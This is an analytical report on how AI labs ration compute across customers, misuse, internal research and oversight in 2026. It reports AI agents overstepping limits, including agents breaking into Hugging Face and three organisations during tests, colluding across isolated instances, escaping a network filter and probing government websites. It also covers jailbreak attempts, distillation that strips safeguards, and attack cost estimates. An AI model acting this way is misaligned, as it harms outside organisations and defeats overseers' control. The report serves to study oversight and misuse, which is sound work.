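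Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which is the injured party and uses the cases to argue for US controls on chip exports. None of the labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's account has some support from the US government. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that three American security agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own data. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected, so the real total may be higher.

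### What a serious attempt costs

A misuser with more money can make more attempts and let the model work longer on each one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, studied the effect of longer attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Ten models tried 71 "capture the flag" tasks, exercises in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output. Five models also tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

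For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Average performance over *N* attempts with a budget of *t* tokens is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (sum of *s*ᵢ over all attempts with *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

This curve can only rise or stay flat as the budget grows. At the largest budget tested, it was still rising for all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and for three of the five on The Last Ones. The test was lenient, because a model counted as still improving if the last doubling of its budget added as little as 0.3 percentage points. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model tested, levelled off at a high score on The Last Ones, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped it much there.

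The value of extra tokens also depends on the task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, while raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. Newer models generally needed fewer output tokens than older ones on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve. A misuser with a fixed amount of money can therefore do more after each release, provided prices don't rise and safeguards don't interfere.

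These token budgets are cheap at Claude Fable 5.2's API prices. The study didn't test Fable 5.2, so the table shows only what the same number of tokens would cost today. The first estimate uses the mix of cached, new and output tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded among developers. The second assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output, as they might be for a model that reasons at length, and splits the rest between cached and new tokens in the same ratio as the first. The third treats every token as output, which is impossible in practice but gives an upper limit on the cost.

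| Budget | Developers' mix | One-tenth output | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capture-the-flag attempt, 50 million tokens | $62 | $250 | $2,000 |
| One attempt at The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | $125 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Five attempts at The Last Ones | $625 | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Five attempts at all 71 capture-the-flag tasks | $22,000 | $89,000 | $710,000 |

The September cases give an idea of criminal groups' budgets, which the groups don't publish. One of the attackers in Anthropic's account claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies it had also broken into and extorted. The smaller reward would pay for four attempts at The Last Ones at $500 each. A state could easily afford the whole set of tests. The same report describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. The operation's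 salaries alone must have cost far more than the tests.

Per-minute limits would hardly slow such an attempt. With the developers' mix, about 4.3 million of every 100 million tokens are uncached input, which Anthropic's lowest standard tier for Fable 5.2 allows in nine minutes. If a tenth of the 100 million tokens were output, the output limit would make the attempt take at least 100 minutes. The tier's spending cap of $500 a month would allow one to four attempts.

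Many individuals could afford the $500 for a single serious attempt, so wealth matters less here than the casual-use argument implies. Money does matter for repeating the attempt against many targets and for paying people to check the results. A real target may also be harder to attack than a practice one, particularly if its defenders notice and respond.

### How limits still help

A rate limit restrains someone with one account and no easy way to get another. A teenager trying to break into a school's computers with a $20 subscription will quickly use up the newest model's allowance, and may give up or switch to a weaker model. Larger operations can get more accounts, but each one costs money to set up and the provider may ban it. If a limit forces an operation to use ten times as many accounts, it raises its account costs about tenfold.

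Caps also limit the damage a misuser can do before being banned. If the lab takes *D* days to find and close *N* accounts, the misuser can make at most *N* × *c* × *D* requests before then. Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002 and banned accounts as it found them. A spending cap similarly limits the loss from a stolen key. Someone who used a key from the lowest standard tier for three weeks could spend at most $500, or $1,000 if the three weeks spanned two calendar months. With a key from the highest tier, three weeks of use could cost the owner up to $400,000.

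Misusers who spread their traffic to stay under a cap also leave traces. In the February campaigns, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thought DeepSeek did this partly to get more throughput, which suggests that per-account limits were constraining it. Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed instruction, which let Anthropic trace them to a single effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). GTG-1002's sustained activity also eventually led to its detection.

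Most of these benefits come from year-round caps. A launch limit tightens them for only a few weeks, and usually for subscribers rather than API customers. A pause on new sign-ups could do more against misusers who keep needing new accounts. But the pauses at Moonshot and OpenAI covered new subscriptions, or only the most expensive plan, and didn't affect existing accounts. A launch may also make misuse harder to spot, because honest customers' traffic jumps at the same time.

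### Measures aimed at misuse

Classifiers screen each request by its purpose, so they can stop a misuser who sends only one request. Zhipu, the Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because, Anthropic observed, they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

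This helps explain why Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable in the period it reviewed. Fable was also new, and its price and limits might have kept hackers away. In Zhipu's case, at least, the safeguards were the deciding factor.

Classifiers have also pushed users towards weaker models. A researcher working on a dangerous strain of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in the group of models with the lightest safeguards. Anthropic estimated that these models mostly gave clerical help and that a stronger one would have contributed much more.

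However, a classifier often can't distinguish medical research from weapons work, because the same study of a toxin may serve either. Two other researchers redesigned toxins with Claude largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were looking for new compounds that might also become drugs. Anthropic concluded that it should offer the strongest biological abilities only to users it has checked. It had already restricted hacking with Mythos Preview in this way, according to its *System Card* (2026).

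Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Anthropic may ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. The checks can be slow to work against a determined operator. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

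Monitoring across accounts most directly addresses the weakness of per-account caps. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This suits harms that require many requests, because a campaign of millions of requests shows repeated patterns. It is less useful against someone who succeeds after an hour. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

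### Models outside any lab's control

None of these measures covers a model whose weights anyone can download, as Moonshot planned to allow for Kimi K3. A misuser who runs such a model privately has no account for a lab to cap, check or ban.

Some limits can still be useful despite open models, because open models tend to arrive later than the best closed ones. Just Security, another website on law and security, reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. That is only a rough guide to the lag of open models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open models come from elsewhere. The lag may also be smaller than average for the specific ability a misuser wants.

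If the lag is close to seven months, a launch limit of a few weeks ends long before an open model catches up. During those weeks, a misuser who needs the newest model's abilities can't download a substitute, but one who can work with older abilities doesn't need the new model. GTG-1002 ran its campaign with the Claude models available in September 2025, which Chinese labs would have matched by about April 2026 at the average lag.

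Distillation shortens this lag, and a copied model rarely keeps the original's safeguards. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. Copying a model takes many answers, but it can lead to harms that need only a few successes, such as a single break-in, because the copy has no rate limit. Lawfare reported that Anthropic told US lawmakers Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner. This is a prediction by an interested party, but it gives labs a reason to limit the total number of answers one organisation can collect, however many accounts it uses.

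Few amateurs can afford to rent enough chips to run a large open model themselves. Someone who needs only a few long runs could instead pay a hosting company by the token, but the company may also watch for misuse.

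## Is the laboratory's own use rationed?

The lab that trained a model can run it without an account, an API key or a subscription. Its staff and agents can start using it before the launch, and customer rate limits don't slow them afterwards. But they still need chips, which come from the same supply that serves customers.

### Use before the launch

A model can do useful work before it is ready to sell. The lab runs unfinished versions during training to test them, then runs the finished model to check it for dangerous abilities and connect it to products such as ChatGPT or Claude Code. In the meantime, staff can also use the model to write code or analyse experiments.

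Customer limits apply to accounts, so a lab can exempt its own staff's accounts or give them a much higher cap.

OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra at least 27 days before its first customers. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so staff were already using the model by then. The first customers got it on 3 September. This head start was longer than the 19 days for which OpenAI later stopped selling its $200 plan.

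Some models never reach customers. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had run the model enough to discover this before there was any customer use to limit.

### One pool of chips

A lab can run training, research, internal use and customer requests on the same chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on hardware from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and assigns each kind of work to the chips that suit it best.

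The trade-off between training and serving customers can change within a day. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic was using a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, most of them for inference. It used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more. In April 2026 Axios reported, based on one unnamed source, that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs.

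In both reports, Anthropic delayed research to serve customers first. This is inconvenient for the researchers but sensible for the company, because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, while customers want prompt answers. The reports don't show how much training Anthropic moved or whether it delayed any new model.

A peak-hour cap on customers shifts this balance towards research only if it prevents some of their use rather than moving it to another time. Suppose a lab has 100 chips. Customers want 70 of them during the 12 busy hours of the day and 30 during the 12 quiet hours, and research gets the rest, so each side uses 1,200 chip-hours a day. If the lab limits customers to 60 chips at busy times and they give up the work that no longer fits, their use falls to 1,080 chip-hours and research gets 1,320, or 10% more. If they do that work in the quiet hours instead, both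 sides still use 1,200.

Chips are also not fully interchangeable. OpenAI notes that training a frontier model, answering huge numbers of requests and running agents around the clock place different demands on chips, networks and power. Chips that customers leave idle may be too few, too slow or too far apart for a large training run, though they could still run small experiments or the lab's own agents.

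### How Anthropic divided its spending

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best public figures on this trade-off. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate how the company divided that spending.

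| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | 2.3-fold |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | 4.9-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |

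Anthropic reports the total cost and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the most that free access could have cost. Subtracting the costs of paid and free access from the total leaves a minimum for training, research and internal use.

A lab can keep customer limits tight while giving research more computing power. During these six months, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak times and had repeated outages. Yet it spent about 2.5 times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers. About 71% of the growth in its spending since the first half of 2025 went to its own work.

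The shortage for customers was therefore partly a choice. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its spending on research and internal use to serving paying customers, it would have spent about 25% more on them. That might have removed some of the limits while slowing work on its next models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

These figures measure spending, which is only a rough guide to chip-hours. A chip on an old contract may cost much less per hour than the same chip rented at short notice. Research also tends to keep chips less busy than a major training run does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute this to waiting between experiments, failed jobs and debugging. A dollar spent on research may therefore pay for fewer calculations than one spent on a final training run.

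The half-year totals also don't show what happened in the weeks after a launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it three days later, so customers could use it for only a few days of the period. If a lab moved many chips to customers for a launch and back a month later, the six-month total would barely change. The figures also don't separate staff and agents running the newest model from training and experiments.

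### When more chips arrive

A lab that can get more chips can also serve more customers without taking chips from research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which about $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter, more than in the first half.

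Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customer demand led it to buy costlier short-term capacity in the third quarter (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). It may have paid the higher price because taking chips from research to serve those customers would have hurt it more. It may also have taken some chips from research, but no public figures divide the third-quarter total by use.

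Over a longer period, the computing power available to customers and to researchers can grow together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reported, citing two people who knew the company's plans, that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If it doubled its computing power and kept the same split, customers and researchers would each have twice as much.

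### OpenAI's split is less certain

OpenAI is privately held, so outsiders have to estimate its spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 1.2 million for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

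OpenAI's leaked accounts show a similar shift towards customers. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* put research and development at $7.81 billion in 2024 and the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers, at $2.65 billion. According to TechSpot, research and development rose to $19.18 billion in 2025 and the cost of revenue to $7.5 billion. Serving costs grew 2.8-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for research. Research costs include salaries and much else besides chips, so the ratio of research to serving costs would greatly overstate research's share of the computing power.

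OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a rough indication of how it divided its computing power, since Microsoft supplied much of it. According to *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion counted as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Research was about 64% of these two categories combined, well above Epoch AI's estimate of half. But the payments may cover more than computing power, and OpenAI also bought from other suppliers.

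There is no 2026 figure for OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, and Sacra cites a projected inference cost of $14.1 billion. Inference would then be 28% of compute spending, close to Anthropic's 27%, but the dollar figures come from different sources and may not count the same costs. They may also be out of date, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending rose sharply in the second half of the year.

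OpenAI's long-range plans also favour its own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes early-2026 forecasts in which the company would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, or about two-thirds, going to training.

### What the labs do with their share

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments, models they never release and synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

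Some of this work is also internal use. A lab has to run a model to produce synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the lab adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts, so much of the computing goes into running the model. Training and use therefore overlap, and a lab couldn't easily separate them in its accounts.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work, so the measure needs an outside check.

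Anthropic's programmers rely on Claude even more. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. But Demirer and colleagues found among developers on GitHub that the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of finished products.

In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this, OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

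Anthropic has looked for a sustained doubling of its rate of research progress and has not yet found one. That fits with its 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The calculation is crude, because the share of work that Claude leads may not match the share of time it saves, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

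### How much computing power do the agents need?

Running 30,000 agents may take only a small part of a lab's budget. Suppose each agent completes an average developer's instruction, as Zhu and colleagues measured it, every ten minutes around the clock. At Fable 5.2's API prices of about $1.75 per instruction, the agents would use $315,000 worth of tokens an hour, or about $1.4 billion in half a year.

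Anthropic pays much less than its customers do. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost it about 15 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio the agents would cost Anthropic about $200 million, or between 3% and 4% of what it spent on training, research and internal use in those six months. If they worked ten times as fast, they would cost about a third of that spending. The true share could be outside this range, because nobody has published what the agents do or which models they run, and Anthropic probably had fewer of them earlier in the year.

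The experiments that agents set up may use far more computing power than the agents themselves. An agent can write the code for a training experiment in minutes, and the experiment can then occupy hundreds of chips for days. If agents help researchers prepare three times as many experiments of the same size while the supply of chips only doubles, a third of the experiments will have to wait, or experiments will have to be made smaller. This could partly explain why Anthropic has so many agents but has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, though the need for human judgement could also be a reason.

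More capable agents therefore give a lab a reason to keep more chips for itself. The blogger Zvi concluded from a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will be reluctant to give up research computing, even when paying customers are waiting.

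### Budgets inside the lab

Research groups inside a lab also compete for computing power. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, called the search for it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" in September, according to The Indian Express. While one team trains a large experimental model, other teams can't use those chips. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that staying at the frontier depends on securing enough compute "to sustain all our workloads".

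Internal use is therefore limited too, but a shortage affects it differently from customer use. A customer's rate limit usually applies regardless of what a request is for, so a subscriber may run out halfway through an important job. A lab's managers know what their teams are working on and can give the best project all the chips it needs. In the earlier example of 100 units of demand and 50 of capacity, serving the highest-impact work first preserved 84% of the impact, compared with 50% under equal cuts. If managers choose well, a shortage inside the lab mostly eliminates less promising experiments.

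Managers can cancel the best project, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed. The published accounts don't show how many requests for chips the labs turn down, or whether individual researchers have token budgets, as employees at some other companies do.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work for safety reasons, after agents acted outside their permissions. The most serious case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

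The attack did not depend on a launch, and no limit on customers could have prevented it. It also shows that a lab's internal use can affect outsiders directly, as well as through the next model it helps build.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which two of its Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. A month later, it said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

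The September case was smaller but led to the broadest pause. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use that let them operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

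| Date | Lab | What it paused | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger controls | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Unknown |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack on Hugging Face | Unknown |
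| Reported 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks and external hacking tests | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the learning tasks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent's escape from a network filter, or the probing of government websites | Unknown |

These pauses show that labs sometimes restrict their own use of their models. For a few weeks, OpenAI's researchers could not do some kinds of work, however many chips they had. A researcher whose company has stopped a training run cannot get around the limit by buying credits or switching to a rival, as a subscriber who reaches a cap usually can.

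But the pauses were narrow or short. OpenAI's two-week pause covered training for release, and in August Anthropic stopped only its riskier tasks. OpenAI said it would lift the September pause when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, less than eight weeks later. The labs also decided for themselves when to stop and resume.

Training and customers can use the same chips, so limiting one can free capacity for the other. OpenAI probably resumed sales of its $200 plan on 29 September, within days of announcing its broadest pause. The pause may have left it with spare capacity, but we can't tell from the dates alone, and chips set up for training may not have suited ChatGPT.

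## Do launch limits give human overseers time to respond?

Human overseers are people who can judge a new model independently of the team that sells it, such as regulators, government testers, outside evaluators and a lab's own safety staff. A launch limit gives them, at most, some time before anyone uses the model for something consequential. To respond to a capability jump, they also need evidence of what the model does and the power to stop or narrow its use.

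### What overseers get from a capacity limit

Overseers respond in time only if they can gather evidence, make a decision and put it into effect before consequential use begins. OpenAI's pause on its $200 plan delayed that use by up to 19 days for new subscribers, but not for customers who already had access. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra at least 27 days before its launch, so overseers who began work on launch day could not have responded before staff started using it.

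Outside reviews also take longer than most launch limits. The longest limit with a known end lasted about six weeks. METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report. It published its reviews of two sections of the August report at least 50 and 66 days after that report.

A limit can reduce harm while a lab investigates a fault. Suppose a harmful fault appears once in every million requests, and customers send a million requests a day. About ten more cases will occur during a ten-day investigation, or about five if a limit halves use. But the limit also makes the first cases appear half as often, so the lab takes twice as long to notice the fault. A rate limit also doesn't require the lab to share any evidence of the fault with a regulator.

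A regulator cannot extend a capacity limit. If new chips arrive the day after an evaluator finds a serious fault, the company can still lift the limit. A safety-based restriction is better suited to oversight because it lasts until the danger has passed, though the company usually decides when that is.

| What overseers need | Capacity limit | Safety-based restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Until chips arrive or demand falls | Until the developer trusts its safeguards |
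| Evidence | Usage records, which the company keeps | Tests and reports from vetted users, some of them public |
| Power | The company decides | The company decides, unless a government intervenes |

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

The main example of a safety-based restriction is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It added in a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

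Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described sceptics who wondered whether the reason was simply that Anthropic couldn't handle the demand. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that US officials objected to expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing both security and computing power. They included David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) added that officials feared new users would interfere with the government's own use.

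An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Dario Amodei said in a June interview with Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. He also denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power by any reasonable standard, but acknowledged that it had planned for tenfold annual growth and that revenue had more than tripled in one quarter.

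Both explanations could be true for April, when Anthropic was also rationing its subscribers' usage. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less money by withholding a model as a precaution, so new chips increase the pressure to release it.

Later evidence favours the safety explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is on general sale while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The two should need about the same computing power per token, so a shortage of chips can't explain the difference in access. This doesn't show which reason mattered most in April, before Anthropic had the safeguards it later built into Fable.

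### How many flaws did the defenders fix?

The defenders had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards against hacking. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software.

Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest were confirmed as serious at the same rate, there would be almost 3,900 serious flaws in total. Maintainers had patched 75 by then, about 2% of that estimate.

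The patched share is higher, but still low, among the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The table combines Anthropic's May update with November figures from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Flaws included | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical, in open-source software | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| 2 November | All severities, in open-source software | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

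In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. The others were overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

Many of the reports were months old by November, so only the last two reasons could explain much of the backlog. Maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, which is at most about three a day since the April launch. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four years. Some of those reports may be wrong or unimportant, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without the usual outside check. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found.

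VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference from its own figure of 629. VulnCheck, a security company, sells information about vulnerabilities and has criticised the project from the start. It also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This suggests that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared or that early repairs worked, but the count can't show which.

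Organisations that repaired their own code moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said these organisations were faster because they didn't have to rely on volunteers or coordinate with outsiders.

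In October, Anthropic published results from a survey of its partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported more than 9,300 patches so far and noted that only 33 organisations had supplied figures. So the nine weeks helped well-staffed software owners far more than volunteer projects, because open-source software was shorter of people to fix it than of time.

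### How long does a head start last?

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months. Counting from April, defenders would have a head start of eight to 14 months over those models. That is enough time for many repairs and far longer than any launch limit, but Anthropic can't extend it because it doesn't control when its competitors catch up.

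The head start was less secure than a list of 50 approved organisations suggests. In late April, according to The Star, Anthropic was investigating a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos. Even one such leak could matter, because an attacker may need very little use of the model to break into a system.

A software flaw also stays secret for less time when several models can find it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reported that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90. The company said its models were increasingly finding vulnerabilities that someone else had already found. It will allow longer for critical infrastructure and include a suggested fix where it can.

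Outsiders have had trouble checking how much the restriction achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic, however, cited the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

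Anthropic has since begun publishing a hash (a string of characters computed from the flaw's details) for each flaw in its ledger. If it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Until then, an overseer can see that Anthropic recorded something but can't tell whether it was important.

### Who had to wait?

The first partners were mostly large American companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access only in the June expansion, eight weeks after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

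Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the strongest defensive tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 partners in June would have been one in a thousand of those who needed them. The rest could use weaker public models. The partners maintain widely used software, so their repairs also protected many more people than had access, but a hospital's own unusual systems might still have gone unchecked.

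### A government stops a model

Anthropic meant Fable 5 to give the public most of Mythos's abilities without its hacking skills. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attacks.

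Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, which showed that a government could stop a frontier model within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

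According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the evidence behind the directive was weak. The government's letter gave no details, and officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults. Anthropic said the demonstration had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic was losing sales when it gave this account, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that would make it do so through a transparent process based on technical facts.

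The order shows the harm that power can do without a precise way to use it, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

### Two kinds of limit on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined a capacity limit with a safety-based restriction when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios, Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules, and the company planned to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

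More chips could shorten the queue for Astra without making it any safer to drop the refusals.

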